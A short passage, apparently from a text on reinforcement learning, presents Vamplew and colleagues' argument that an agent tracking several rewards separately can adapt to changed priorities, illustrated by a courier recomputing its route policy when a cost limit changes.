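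Vamplew and colleagues also reverse the argument about generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so an agent built for several rewards can handle one, but not vice versa. This is true of the problems themselves, though many methods for constrained problems, including policy mixtures and multiplier updates, repeatedly call a single-reward solver. Their more practical argument is that an agent that observes its rewards separately can learn about objectives that do not matter yet and adapt quickly when priorities change. A courier that has recorded the reward and cost of each route can recompute its policy as soon as the limit changes, which it could not do if it had recorded only $r - 1.5c$.
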